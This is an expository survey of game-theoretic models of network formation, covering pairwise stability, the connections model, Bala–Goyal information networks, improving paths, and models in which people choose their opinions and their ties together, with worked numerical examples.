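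Some ties need only one person's decision. A researcher can cite a paper, and a shop can link to a supplier's website, without asking anyone. *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000) studies ties of this kind, and the person who creates a tie bears its whole cost. Friendships and trade agreements need the consent of both sides, although either side can end them alone. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) studies these, with each side bearing its own cost. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) describes a version that mixes the two rules, in which one person requests a tie and bears its cost while the other accepts at no cost. An unanswered request still has a cost for the person who made it.

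A tie may benefit only the two people it connects, or it may also benefit others in the network. Someone who befriends a well-connected colleague hears that colleague's news and, a little later, news from the colleague's friends. But a contact's other ties can also do harm. In Jackson and Wolinsky's model of joint research, for example, a co-author who takes on another project has less time for the existing one.

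### What counts as settled when both must agree

Suppose Ola, Pia, Rik and Sam are freelancers who could pass one another work. Each privately lists the people they want ties with, and a tie forms when two people list each other. Roger Myerson proposed this game in 1991. All four leaving their lists blank is a Nash equilibrium, as in Jackson's example of simultaneous announcements.

The weakness affects many networks besides the empty one. Gilles proves that a network can arise in a Nash equilibrium of this game exactly when nobody would gain by cutting one or more of their own ties. A missing tie never rules out a network, because nobody can add a tie alone. If an extra tie always benefits both people it connects, all 64 possible networks among four people can therefore arise in a Nash equilibrium, from no ties to all six.

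Pairwise stability, which Jackson and Wolinsky introduced, repairs this by letting two people act together on the tie between them. Write $u_i(g)$ for node $i$'s payoff in network $g$, and $g+ij$ or $g-ij$ for the same network with the tie between $i$ and $j$ added or removed. The network is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- for every tie $ij$ in $g$, $u_i(g) \ge u_i(g-ij)$ and $u_j(g) \ge u_j(g-ij)$;
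- for every missing tie $ij$, if $u_i(g+ij) > u_i(g)$, then $u_j(g+ij) < u_j(g)$.

In a pairwise stable network, no one gains by cutting a tie, and no missing tie would help one end without hurting the other. When extra ties always benefit both ends, only the complete network, which has every possible tie, meets these conditions.

Pairwise stability applies to one tie at a time, so it doesn't rule out networks in which someone would gain by cutting several ties at once. In one of Gilles's examples, three people who all have ties with one another get 3 each, and the network is pairwise stable. But the third person would get 0 by cutting just one of her ties and 5 by cutting both. Pairwise Nash equilibrium excludes such networks by combining pairwise stability's condition on missing ties with the Nash condition that nobody gains by cutting any number of their ties.

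The two concepts often give the same networks. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008), in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*, prove that this happens exactly when nobody in a pairwise stable network would gain by cutting several ties at once. They show that this condition holds in many standard models. It fails in Gilles's example because each tie is worth keeping only while the other exists. Ties that carry news usually substitute for each other, because someone who cuts one tie may still hear from the lost contact through another. Cutting both therefore hurts more than the two separate losses combined.

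A network is strongly stable if no group of any size could make some members better off and none worse off by adding ties among its members and cutting any of their ties. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, considers this more suitable for a few firms that know one another's business than for friendships in a large society. Often no network is strongly stable. Gilles instead favours keeping individual choice and changing what people expect. If each person trusts others to accept any tie that would benefit them, blank lists are no longer self-sustaining when ties are valuable. In the version he developed with Sudipta Sarangi, the resulting networks are a subset of the pairwise stable ones.

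### The connections model

Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model is the standard example of ties whose benefits reach friends of friends. Each node gets

$$u_i(g) = \sum_{j \ne i} \delta^{\,d(i,j)} - c\, n_i,$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of ties on the shortest path between $i$ and $j$, $n_i$ is the number of ties $i$ has, and $c$ is what each end pays for a tie. The number $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\delta = 0.5$, a friend is worth 0.5, a friend's friend 0.25 and the next person along 0.125. Someone whom no path reaches is worth nothing.

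Which network gives the highest total payoff? Consider a connected group of $m$ nodes with $k$ ties. Each tie gives its two ends $\delta$ each and costs them $c$ each. The remaining pairs are at least two steps apart, so each person in them gets at most $\delta^2$ from the other. The total is therefore at most

$$m(m-1)\delta^2 + 2k(\delta - \delta^2 - c).$$

If $c < \delta - \delta^2$, every extra tie raises this limit, and the complete network is best. If $c > \delta - \delta^2$, every extra tie lowers it, so the group should have as few ties as possible, which is $m-1$. A star, in which one central node has a tie with everybody else and there are no other ties, has exactly $m-1$ ties and leaves every other pair two steps apart. It therefore reaches the limit, with a total of

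$$(m-1)\big[2(\delta - c) + (m-2)\delta^2\big].$$

The total payoff per member rises with $m$, so one star including all $n$ nodes beats several smaller ones. Its total payoff is positive when $c < \delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$. Above that cost, the best network is empty.

Pairwise stability depends on what the two people in each tie gain from it. Two people without a tie are at least two steps apart, so a tie adds at least $\delta - \delta^2 - c$ to each of their payoffs. When this is positive, they always form it. At higher costs, the outer people in a star don't gain from ties with one another, and the person at the centre keeps each tie as long as $\delta > c$, because each outer person provides only the direct benefit $\delta$. Once $c$ exceeds $\delta$, nobody will keep a tie to someone who has no other ties.

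| Cost of a tie | Highest total payoff | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| $c < \delta - \delta^2$ | Complete | Complete only |
| $\delta - \delta^2 < c < \delta$ | Star | Star, often with others |
| $\delta < c < \delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$ | Star | Empty, sometimes with others, but never the star |
| $c > \delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$ | Empty | Empty only |

Individual choices therefore produce the highest total payoff when tie costs are very low or very high, but may not in between. The mismatch is worst in the third range, which widens as the network grows. With $\delta = 0.5$, this range covers tie costs from 0.5 to 0.75 for four nodes and from 0.5 to 1.5 for ten.

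### A star that its centre abandons

Suppose the four freelancers have $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.6$. With Ola at the centre of a star, Pia, Rik and Sam each get $0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 - 0.6 = 0.4$, and Ola gets $3 \times 0.5 - 3 \times 0.6 = -0.3$. The total of 0.9 is the highest any network of four can reach, but Ola gains 0.1 from each tie she cuts, including the last.

| Network | Payoffs | Total | Who would change it |
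|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0 for everyone | 0 | Nobody |
| One tie | −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | −0.2 | Either end cuts it |
| Line of three, one person left out | 0.15, −0.2, 0.15, 0 | 0.1 | The middle person cuts a tie |
| Line of four | 0.275, 0.05, 0.05, 0.275 | 0.65 | A middle person cuts the tie to the nearer end |
| Star | −0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9 | The centre cuts a tie |
| Ring | 0.05 for everyone | 0.2 | Anyone cuts a tie |
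| All six ties | −0.3 for everyone | −1.2 | Anyone cuts a tie |

In each of the other four network shapes that four people can form, someone would also cut a tie or two people would add one, so only the empty network is pairwise stable. Yet *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks* (Jackson, 2001) shows that all four would be better off in a line for any $c$ between $\delta$ and $\delta + \delta^2/2$. They can't build the line one tie at a time, because the first tie leaves both people it connects worse off. If all four could agree to form the line, they would leave the empty network, so the example has no strongly stable network.

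If each outer node could pay Ola slightly more than 0.1, she would keep the star. A later section covers such payments.

High costs can also produce too many ties. Suppose a fifth freelancer joins and the cost falls to 0.55. A ring of five is now pairwise stable, because a freelancer who cut a tie would save 0.55 but lose 0.5625 in benefits by moving to the end of a line. The ring has five ties and a total payoff of 2.0, whereas a star would have four ties and a total of 2.6. Jackson and Wolinsky give an example with 16 nodes, $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. Four nodes are the corners of a tetrahedron, and two more nodes lie along each of its six edges. This network is pairwise stable with 18 ties and a total payoff of about 140, whereas a star would have 15 ties and a total of about 167.

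### When one person can make the tie

Nash equilibrium is much more informative when ties don't require consent, because each person can then add ties as well as cut them. *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) analyses a one-way model in which each of $n$ people holds information worth $V$. A person who makes a tie to someone gets that person's information and everything that person gets from others, but nothing flows back along the tie. Information keeps its full value as it passes along ties. Each person's payoff is $V$ times the number of people whose information they have, including themselves, minus $c$ for every tie they made.

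In a Nash equilibrium of this model, either everyone can reach everyone else or there are no ties. Even so, when $c < V$, there are 58 equilibrium networks for four people and more than 20,000 for six.

In many of these equilibria, someone could switch ties without lowering their payoff. Suppose that in a group of four, the other three each make a tie to Ola, and she makes one to each of them. With $V = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, Pia gets 3.5. She would get the same if she replaced her tie to Ola with one to Rik, because he hears everything from Ola. The star is a Nash equilibrium, but this makes it not a strict one.

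The same idea implies that nobody receives more than one tie in a strict equilibrium. If two people both had ties to a third, either could replace that tie with one to the other and lose nothing, because the third person's information would still arrive. If the network isn't empty, everyone must reach everyone, so each person receives exactly one tie and makes exactly one. The only such network is a wheel, a single loop in which each person listens to the next.

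When $c < V$, the wheel is the only strict equilibrium. When $c$ lies between $V$ and $(n-1)V$, both the wheel and the empty network are strict equilibria. For example, with four people, $V = 1$ and $c = 1.5$, each person in the wheel gets $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$ and would get only 1 without their tie. In the empty network everyone gets 1, and anyone who made a tie would get 0.5. When $c > (n-1)V$, only the empty network is a strict equilibrium. Whenever $c < (n-1)V$, the wheel also has the highest total payoff, since no network with fewer than $n$ ties lets everyone reach everyone.

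Bala and Goyal then let people revise their ties. In each period, everyone has some chance of keeping their current ties, and otherwise chooses a best response to the previous network, picking at random if several are equally good. From any starting network, this process ends in the wheel if $c < V$, and in the wheel or the empty network if $c > V$. Seven people can form about four trillion networks, but with suitable revision rates the simulated process reached a wheel in under 40 periods on average when $c < V$. Without the random choice among equally good options, people could stay in any of the many equilibria that aren't strict. If everybody revised in every period, some groups of four would switch back and forth between two networks forever.

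Small changes in the assumptions alter who forms the ties and bears their cost, and sometimes the network's shape. If information flows both ways along a tie and keeps its full value, the non-empty strict equilibrium is a star in which the centre forms every tie. If an outer person formed one, they could redirect it to any other member and reach just as many people, so the equilibrium wouldn't be strict. *Core and periphery in networks* assumes instead that benefits fade with distance and that each further contact adds less than the one before, and it finds a star in which the outer people form the ties. The centre forms none, yet earns more than anyone else. A star in data is therefore weak evidence about costs unless the researcher also knows who started each tie.

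### Looking for stable networks

Ten people can form 45 mutual ties, each present or absent, so there are $2^{45}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{13}$, possible networks. Checking one network for pairwise stability is quick because it only requires going through the 45 pairs, but checking all the networks is slow. If the nodes are identical, it is enough to check one network of each shape, which reduces the 64 networks of four people to 11 and the networks of ten people to about 12 million. With twenty people, there are more than $10^{38}$ shapes, which is too many to check.

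The alternative is to start from some network and follow the changes that people would want to make. Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, call such a sequence an improving path. Each step either removes a tie that one of the two people it connects wants to cut, or adds a tie that benefits at least one of the two and hurts neither. A network is pairwise stable exactly when no improving path leads out of it. Ola's three cuts, from the star to the empty network, form an improving path.

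An improving path can leave everybody worse off. In the co-author model, each joint project gives researcher $i$

$$\frac{1}{n_i} + \frac{1}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i n_j},$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of projects that the two partners have. Suppose four researchers work in two separate pairs, so that each gets 3. Two people from different pairs start a project together and rise to 3.25, while their neglected partners fall to 2. The neglected partners then start their own project, which gives everyone 2.5. The last two possible projects follow one after the other, and each benefits the pair that starts it. Everyone now works with everyone and gets about 2.33. Jackson reports that this is the only pairwise stable network for four researchers.

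A path can also cycle. Jackson's survey includes an example from Jackson and Watts in which four traders gain more as they reach more people. In convenient units, the gain is 12 for each member of a connected pair, 16 in a group of three and 18 in a group of four, and a tie costs each end 5. The traders start as two pairs, Ola with Pia and Rik with Sam, and each gets 7. Pia and Rik form a tie and rise to 8. Rik then cuts his tie with Sam and rises to 11. This leaves Pia with two ties and a payoff of 6, so she cuts her tie with Rik and returns to 7. Rik and Sam, who now have no ties, form one, which restores the original network. No network of four traders is pairwise stable in this example. In general, if no stable network exists, there must be a cycle, because there are only finitely many networks and an improving change leads from each one to another.

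A potential function rules out cycles here, as it did for opinions. If some function of the network rises with every improving change, a sequence of such changes can't return to where it started. Any network that maximises this function is pairwise stable.

When several networks are stable, the starting point and the order of meetings affect which one forms. Alison Watts studied a process that starts with no ties and picks one pair at random in each period, which adds or cuts its tie if the change is an improving one. Suppose the four freelancers have $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$, so stars and lines of four are the only pairwise stable networks. The first pair to meet forms a tie. With probability 1/5, the next new tie connects the other two people, and the two pairs later join into a line. Otherwise a third person joins one of the first two, and the fourth then joins the middle person with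 probability 1/3 and an end person with probability 2/3. The star therefore forms with probability $4/5 \times 1/3 = 4/15$, although it has a higher total payoff than the line (2.1 against 1.85). If $c$ were above 0.5, this process would never leave the empty network.

Jackson and Watts let the process run forever and add mistakes. With a small probability, the opposite of what the pair intended happens, so a tie that nobody wants forms or a valued one breaks. No network is then permanent, but some take more mistakes to leave than others, and the process spends most of its time in these. In the freelancers' example, a single mistake can turn a star into a line or a line into a star, though the first happens more often. As mistakes become rare, the network is a line about three quarters of the time and a star one quarter. Mistakes thus get the group out of the empty network but do not reliably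 lead it to the best one. In some of the cases that Jackson and Watts study, the process selects inefficient networks even though an efficient one is pairwise stable. Finding the selected networks usually means comparing many sequences of mistakes. *A Characterization of Stochastically Stable Networks* (Tercieux and Vannetelbosch, 2004) defines a stricter form of pairwise stability that identifies the selected network directly whenever some network satisfies it.

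All these processes assume that people look only one step ahead. In the line of four with $c = 0.6$, a middle person gains 0.1 by cutting the tie to the nearer end, but the remaining ties are then cut too, and she ends with nothing. Someone who foresaw this would keep the tie. Jackson finds short-sighted behaviour plausible in large networks, where people can't predict how others will react, but less plausible for a few airlines choosing alliance partners. A later section describes laboratory tests of how far ahead people actually look.

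### Networks that are too regular

Stars, wheels and complete networks are rare among real people. Real social networks tend to be clustered, and a few members often have far more ties than the rest, without forming a star. Gilles concedes that the equilibrium networks in this literature usually lack these features, which he calls "a severe limitation". He attributes this to models that describe a finished network instead of its growth, but Bala and Goyal's model does describe growth and still ends in a wheel.

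The regularity arises more directly because these models give every node the same payoff function. Varying the costs is enough to change the outcome. Suppose six people work in two offices of three, with $\delta = 0.5$ as before. A tie costs each end 0.2 within an office and 0.8 between offices. Everyone then has a tie with everyone else in their office, because each such tie adds at least 0.25 for each end. A first tie between the offices gives each end $0.5 + 2 \times 0.25 = 1$, so two people will form it. A second would add at most 0.5 for either end, so nobody wants it. Every pairwise stable network therefore consists of two fully connected groups with one tie between them. Its average clustering is 0.78, whereas 7 ties placed at random among the 15 pairs would give about 0.36 on average, if anyone with fewer than two ties counts as 0. No two people are more than three steps apart.

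A weakness of this reply is that variation can explain too much. *Partner Heterogeneity Increases the Set of Strict Nash Networks* reports a result of Galeotti and colleagues for the model in which information flows both ways. If costs and values can differ freely across pairs, every network without redundant ties can be a strict equilibrium, even one split into disconnected parts, whereas identical nodes allow only the star and the empty network. A modeller who picks the costs after seeing the network can then fit almost any network. The two-office example avoids this problem only if the costs come from something measured separately, such as the distance between the buildings. Johnson and Gilles's version of the connections model makes costs rise with distance in this way.

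Random influences can also produce irregular networks. Betancourt (2025), in *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation*, combines random meetings with deliberate choices that are subject to individual shocks. If the underlying game has a potential function, the long-run probability of each network is proportional to the exponential of its potential. Suppose two firms can each offer to trade with the other. An offer costs 1, and each firm gains 3 if both make one. The potential is 1 when both offer, 0 when neither does and −1 when only one does. In the long run, both firms offer 61 per cent of the time, neither does 22 per cent and only one does 17 per cent. Without shocks, trade and no trade would both be equilibria, and the model wouldn't give their relative likelihood.

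Betancourt also makes payoffs local. Each person values small patterns of ties around them, such as a reciprocated tie, regardless of who is in the pattern. Jackson and Wolinsky had already tried a different local payoff, in which people benefit only from friends and friends of friends. This prevents long chains, because no two members of a connected stable group can then be more than three steps apart.

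In Betancourt's model, a small change in the value of a pattern can abruptly change the number of ties in a large network. For the two firms above, the share of time in which both offer falls smoothly from 61 to 26 per cent as the gain falls from 3 to 1.5. In a large trading network, however, a gradually rising tax could break up most of the partnerships at once. A model that predicts one shape for each cost range also has sudden changes, but they occur because everyone shares the same threshold, whereas in Betancourt's model they occur despite the shocks.

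But noise and local payoffs together don't make the model realistic. Betancourt proves that, as the number of identical nodes grows, the network comes to resemble an Erdős–Rényi random graph, the model whose clustering was far too low for the web, with a density that depends on the payoffs. If nodes come in several types, ties within and between types form in the same random way, with a different density for each pair of types. The proof also concerns dense networks, in which a person's number of ties grows in proportion to the population, whereas someone who moves from a town to a city doesn't acquire a hundred times as many friends. Of the three replies, letting nodes vary comes closest to the clustering in real data, but it also most needs independent measurements of who differs from whom.

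## Deriving opinions and ties together

Fay, Gus and Hal could change what they said about parking but couldn't drop a neighbour, while the four freelancers could drop one another but held no opinions. Most people can change both what they say and whom they see. Someone who tires of a friend's politics may soften what she says, see the friend less, or do a little of each, depending on how much she values the friendship.

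### A cut-off that follows from the payoff

The simplest payoff that covers both choices adds a flat benefit $v$ and a flat cost $k$ for each tie to the quadratic opinion payoff. Ties are mutual, and each end gets $v$ and bears $k$:

$$u_i = -(z_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{j \text{ tied to } i}\big[v - k - (z_i - z_j)^2\big].$$

On a fixed network, $v - k$ only adds a constant, so this is the game that Bindel and colleagues study, and the best response is still an average. But a node can now also cut a tie, and it gains by doing so whenever the bracket is negative. It therefore keeps a tie only if

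$$|z_i - z_j| < \sqrt{v-k},$$

apart from the borderline case in which it doesn't care.

Bounded-confidence models assume a cut-off of this kind. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, each person repeatedly averages the opinions within a fixed distance of their own and ignores the rest. The modeller chooses that distance, whereas here the value of a tie determines it, so it can change. With $v = 0.45$ and $k = 0.2$ the cut-off is 0.5, and if an easier way of keeping in touch lowers $k$ to 0.09, it rises to 0.6. A model that assumes the cut-off does not predict this rise.

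The cut-off contains a square root only because the disagreement penalty is the squared distance between opinions. With absolute distance, it would be $v - k$. The payoff is also a simple illustration that assumes every tie has the same value for everyone. Published models use similar ingredients in more complicated ways.

The derived cut-off also differs from the assumed one in that it applies to stated opinions, which a tie changes. If two people with no other contacts share a tie, each states a view a third of the way from their own private view to the other's. Suppose their private views are 0.9 apart and the cut-off is 0.5. As strangers they state views 0.9 apart and don't form a tie. If they already have a tie, they state views 0.3 apart and keep it. A survey of private views could therefore find friends whose views are further apart than the cut-off, and strangers whose views are closer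 together than those friends' views.

### Three people, two stable outcomes

Tia, Una and Vic have intrinsic opinions of 0, 0.2 and 0.9, and $v - k = 0.25$, so the cut-off is 0.5. The table gives the opinions they state in equilibrium and their payoffs for each network.

| Ties | Stated opinions (Tia, Una, Vic) | Payoffs | Who would change a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.2, 0.9 | 0, 0, 0 | Tia and Una add one |
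| Tia–Una | 0.067, 0.133, 0.9 | 0.24, 0.24, 0 | Nobody |
| Tia–Una, Una–Vic | 0.163, 0.325, 0.613 | 0.20, 0.38, 0.08 | Tia and Vic add one |
| All three | 0.275, 0.325, 0.5 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.26 | Nobody |

In the other four possible networks, some pair would also add a tie. The group therefore has two stable outcomes, a split in which Vic is alone and a complete network. Everyone is better off in the complete network. But if the three begin as strangers, only Tia and Una are close enough to form a tie, and the process stops at the split.

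This conclusion uses a particular notion of stability. Sadler and Golub (2022), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, define it for games in which people choose both an action and their ties. Everyone's action must be a best response on the current network, and the network must be pairwise stable while everyone's actions stay fixed. Opinions and ties thus change separately, one tie at a time. The split passes this test, but it fails if people may change more at once:

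| What people may do | Vic's best new payoff (now 0) | Does the split survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Add one tie, with all opinions fixed | −0.34 | Yes |
| Vic adds one tie and changes his own opinion | −0.04 | Yes |
| Una and Vic add a tie and both change their opinions | 0.06 | No |
| Vic adds two ties and changes his own opinion | 0.07 | No |

In the last row, Vic states 0.367, the average of his private view and the other two stated views. He loses 0.284 by moving away from his private view but gains 0.356 from the two ties. One tie would not make up for so large a move. Tia and Una accept the ties because he is now within 0.3 of both. In the third row, Una also moves, to 0.287, so Vic only has to come down to 0.593.

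Sadler and Golub defend the separate changes first by noting that people often do decide about these things at different times. They may reconsider a friendship when the friend asks for a favour, and their work habits on some other occasion. Second, if joint changes are allowed, a person who receives an offer has to guess what else the other will change and what she will want to change afterwards. This is a reasonable defence for effort at work but seems weaker for opinions, since a person can make a friend and soften a view in the same conversation. Sadler and Golub mention that Hiller uses a stricter test, in which two people may add a tie and adjust their actions together. Under that test only the complete network would remain.

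At least one stable outcome exists in this model, however many people there are, because the payoffs have a potential function:

$$\Phi = \sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{ties}}\big[(z_i - z_j)^2 - (v-k)\big].$$

A new tie raises both people's payoffs by the same amount, and $\Phi$ falls by that amount, so the outcome with the lowest $\Phi$ is stable. With fixed ties, $\Phi$ had only one minimum. When people can drop ties, a widening gap between two people's opinions raises $\Phi$ only up to 0.25, where the tie is dropped, so $\Phi$ can have several local minima. The split is at one of them, with $\Phi = -0.237$, and the complete network is at another, with $\Phi = -0.415$.

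### Published versions of the joint payoff

Bolletta and Pin (2024), in *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks*, let each person choose whom to listen to, without needing consent, and then state an opinion. The payoff is

$$\sum_{j}\big[V - f(z_i - z_j)^2 - (1-f)(z_i - s_i)^2\big],$$

where the sum runs over the friends the person has chosen, $V$ is the benefit of a friend, and $f$, between 0 and 1, measures flexibility. The cost of leaving one's own view counts once per friend, so the best response is $f$ times the friends' average plus $1-f$ times the person's own view, whether she has one friend or fifty. After each period, the stated opinion becomes the new private one. Bolletta and Pin justify this by cognitive dissonance: people bring their views into line with what they have said.

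Inserting the best response into the payoff shows what a person wants from a set of friends. If $n$ friends state opinions with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the payoff is

$$n\big[V - f(1-f)(s_i - m)^2 - f\sigma^2\big].$$

She wants friends whose average view is close to her own, and she also wants them to agree with one another. These aims can conflict. Suppose $f = 1/2$, $V = 0.06$ and her own view is 0.4. Four colleagues state 0.8 and an old friend states 0.2. Her payoff is 0.08 with only the four colleagues, 0.05 with only the old friend, and about 0.06 with all five. So she drops the old friend, whose view is only half as far from hers as the colleagues' views are. No bounded-confidence rule could produce this, because any distance threshold that includes the colleagues also includes the friend. Bolletta and Pin present their model as a justification for Hegselmann and Krause's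 rule, though they point out this difference. It seems fairer to say that the payoff yields a different rule, which resembles Hegselmann and Krause's when friends hold similar views.

Their main result relates lasting disagreement to the network's diameter in the first period, meaning the number of steps between the two people who are furthest apart. It assumes a very large population whose initial opinions are spread evenly over the range. With a diameter of at most 3, everyone soon agrees. With 5 or more, the society breaks into groups that disagree permanently, even though it began connected. With 4, either can happen, and opinions may also polarise temporarily, gathering in two clusters for a while before merging. Opinions converge most slowly during this polarised stage, when a researcher surveying the society would find it hard to tell whether the division was permanent.

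People can also vary the strength of their ties instead of keeping or cutting them. In *Opinion formation on dynamic networks* (Evans and Fu, 2018), each person adjusts their opinion and the weights of their ties at the same time. The payoff depends on the strength of the opinion, conformity with contacts, and the benefit of having contacts. Evans and Fu derive conditions under which a cohesive community turns into partisan echo chambers, and apply the model to decades of voting records from the US House of Representatives.

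A payoff function can include a cut-off without explaining it. In *Game Theory Based Community-Aware Opinion Dynamics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues keep the network fixed and let people choose which community to belong to. A neighbour in the same community adds to a person's payoff if their opinions differ by less than a threshold, and subtracts from it otherwise. The modellers set this threshold, so the model can't predict how it would change if contact became easier. The paper proves that the choice of communities has a potential function, but only for modified payoffs in which people also count the effect of their choice on their neighbours.

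### Listening to the nearest few

People may have room for only a certain number of contacts. Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala (2013), in *Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, study the K-nearest-neighbour game, in which everybody listens to exactly $K$ others, namely those whose stated opinions are closest to the listener's private one. The ties run one way, as when someone follows an account on a social media site. A person's cost is

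$$\sum_{j \in S_i}(z_i - z_j)^2 + \rho K (z_i - s_i)^2,$$

where $S_i$ is the set of people $i$ listens to and $\rho$ measures stubbornness. The best response gives weight $\rho/(1+\rho)$ to the private opinion and the rest to the friends' average. At $\rho = 1$, the two count equally.

With $K = 1$, listening to the nearest person gives the lowest cost, so the nearest-neighbour rule for choosing friends follows from the cost function, but this isn't true in general for larger $K$. Suppose $K = 2$, $\rho = 1$, and a person privately holds 0 while the others state $-0.2$, 0.2 and 0.25. Listening to the two nearest, $-0.2$ and 0.2, gives a cost of 0.08. Listening to 0.2 and 0.25 gives a cost of only 0.052, because those two opinions are close to each other. In the general game, the nearest-neighbour rule is therefore an assumption about how people pick friends, like the cut-off in bounded-confidence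 models.

An equilibrium need not exist, even with three people. Suppose Fay, Gus and Hal again hold private opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, with $\rho = 1$, but each now listens to only one neighbour. Fay and Hal both listen to Gus, whose opinion is nearest to theirs.

- If Gus listens to Fay, the best responses give 1/6 for Fay, 1/3 for Gus and 2/3 for Hal. Gus's private view is 1/3 away from Fay's statement and only 1/6 away from Hal's, so he should listen to Hal.
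- If Gus listens to Hal, they give 1/3, 2/3 and 5/6. Now Fay is the nearer one, and Gus should listen to her.

Whichever neighbour Gus ignores still listens to him and follows him towards the far side, ending up closer to Gus's private view than the neighbour Gus listens to. Bhawalkar and colleagues rule out every other arrangement, so the game has no pure equilibrium, in which each person settles on a single number. Equilibria in which people randomise still exist. The game lacks the potential function that guaranteed a stable outcome for Tia, Una and Vic, because influence can run one way, as it did between Ida and Jon.

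The trouble also depends on Gus giving all his attention to one neighbour and moving all of it when the other comes slightly closer. If he could split it evenly while Fay and Hal listened to him, the three would state 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, as they did when their ties were fixed, and he would have no reason to favour either side. Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists whenever attention shifts continuously with distance. They also bound how much worse the equilibria can be than the best possible outcome, which a later section covers. A rule that switches friends abruptly may be harmless in a simulation that stops after a fixed number of rounds, but it can leave the theory with no settled outcome to predict.

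### Incentives that determine the shape of a network

Each model so far needs its own calculation. Sadler and Golub instead study what qualitative facts about payoffs alone imply about the network. They assume that a tie's value to each person depends only on the actions of the two people it connects. They then classify payoffs by whether people who take higher actions make better contacts (positive spillovers) or worse ones (negative spillovers), and by whether taking a higher action makes a person want more ties (complements) or fewer (substitutes). When the classification is the same for everyone, only two shapes of network can be stable, leaving aside cases in which people are indifferent about a tie.

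| | Higher actions make better contacts | Higher actions make worse contacts |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher actions make a person want more ties** | Nested; people with more ties take higher actions | Overlapping cliques of people with similar actions |
| **Higher actions make a person want fewer ties** | Overlapping cliques of people with similar actions | Nested; people with more ties take lower actions |

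In a nested network, everyone who has a tie with a less connected person also has one with any better connected person. The top left cell gives this shape because a person with a higher action wants every tie that a person with a lower action wants, and everyone who wants a tie with the second person also wants one with the first. The person with the higher action therefore has ties with all of the other's contacts. In the other shape, people are ordered by their actions, and each has ties with everyone close enough in the order. If two people have a tie, everyone between them has ties with both.

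A study at the US Air Force Academy motivated much of this work. Carrell, Sacerdote and West found that less prepared first-year cadets did better in squadrons with more high-achieving peers. They then designed squadrons to give less prepared cadets more such peers, and those cadets did significantly worse. Sadler and Golub explain this with a model in which a cadet wants a study partner only if the partner's effort is at least half the cadet's own. Effort makes a cadet a better partner but leaves less time for friends, so the model belongs in the bottom left cell.

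They work through three squadrons of five cadets, where each cadet has an ability of 4, 6 or 9. With abilities 4, 4, 6, 6 and 9, everybody studies with everybody, and the weak cadets make an effort of 5.5. Replacing one middling cadet with a strong one raises the weak cadets' effort to 6. If another strong cadet replaces the last middling one, the squadron can break up. Starting from no friendships, the weak cadets form one clique with an effort of 4 and the strong cadets form another with an effort of 9. The complete network is still stable, with the weak cadets at 6.5, but a group of strangers adding one friendship at a time doesn't reach it. Una and Vic are in a similar position, and in both cases a person in the middle could have connected the two sides.

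The explanation fits Carrell and colleagues' survey of the cadets. In the designed squadrons, cadets were more likely to befriend others of similar ability, and weak cadets were less likely to have strong study partners even though more strong cadets were around. But Sadler and Golub built the model after the result was known, and chose ability levels that produce the reversal. The model shows that choice of friends could undo the design. Predicting the results for a new set of squadrons would be a harder test.

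Competition for status belongs in the top right cell. People with more friends have more reason to show off, and those who show off are less pleasant to befriend. In Sadler and Golub's model, each friend adds 1 to a person's payoff, minus $\delta$ for each unit by which that friend outdoes them. In their example, members of larger cliques show off more, which keeps the cliques apart. Ten people all remain friends if $\delta$ is below about 0.35, but can break into cliques of four, three, two and one if it is above 1.

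Sadler and Golub prove that a stable outcome exists in the two nested cells under extra conditions, including that a person's best action rises with other people's. In the clique cells, there may again be no stable outcome. In their example, two people each work hard when alone, which makes each attractive to the other. Once they form a tie, both prefer to slack, so the tie is no longer worth keeping. They cut it, work hard again, and want to form it again.

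Opinions don't satisfy these conditions, because Sadler and Golub's result requires people to agree on who makes a good contact, and Tia prefers someone near 0 while Vic prefers someone near 1. Yet the same overlapping cliques form when people on a line each have ties with everyone within the same distance. A researcher who finds overlapping cliques in a school therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether the pupils seek out similar opinions or sort by effort. Real networks are also less tidy than either shape. Sadler and Golub suggest adding random mistakes or overlaying several networks, such as people's ties at work and at church.

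### Ties redrawn at random

Randomness can also remove the sudden switch in the K-nearest-neighbour game. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, let each person draw $K$ new contacts in every round, with a probability that falls with distance. Person $j$ gets a weight of

$$\exp(-\beta|z_j - s_i|),$$

and the chance of drawing a particular set of contacts is proportional to the product of their weights. Suppose Fay states 1/6 and Hal 2/3, and Gus draws one contact. With $\beta = 10$, he draws Hal 84 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ only 54 per cent. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the original game returns.

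This is a Markov game, in which play moves between states (here, the possible networks) with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the players' actions in it. Each person minimises the total of present and future costs, with later costs counting less. A person who thinks ahead now has a reason to consider how a statement will affect who listens to whom in the next round. The next network depends on the stated opinions but not on the old network, so people have no loyalty to their existing ties and face no penalty for ending them. This makes the model unsuitable for friendships, whose history mattered for Tia, Una and Vic, but plausible for a feed that a website refills each time someone opens it.

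Chen and colleagues study players who learn by optimistic gradient ascent. In each round, every player shifts their strategy in the direction that would have improved their payoff, then goes a step further on the guess that the next round will be similar. Chen and colleagues prove that either play comes close to a Nash equilibrium in some round, or the average total payoff stays above a certain fraction of the best attainable.

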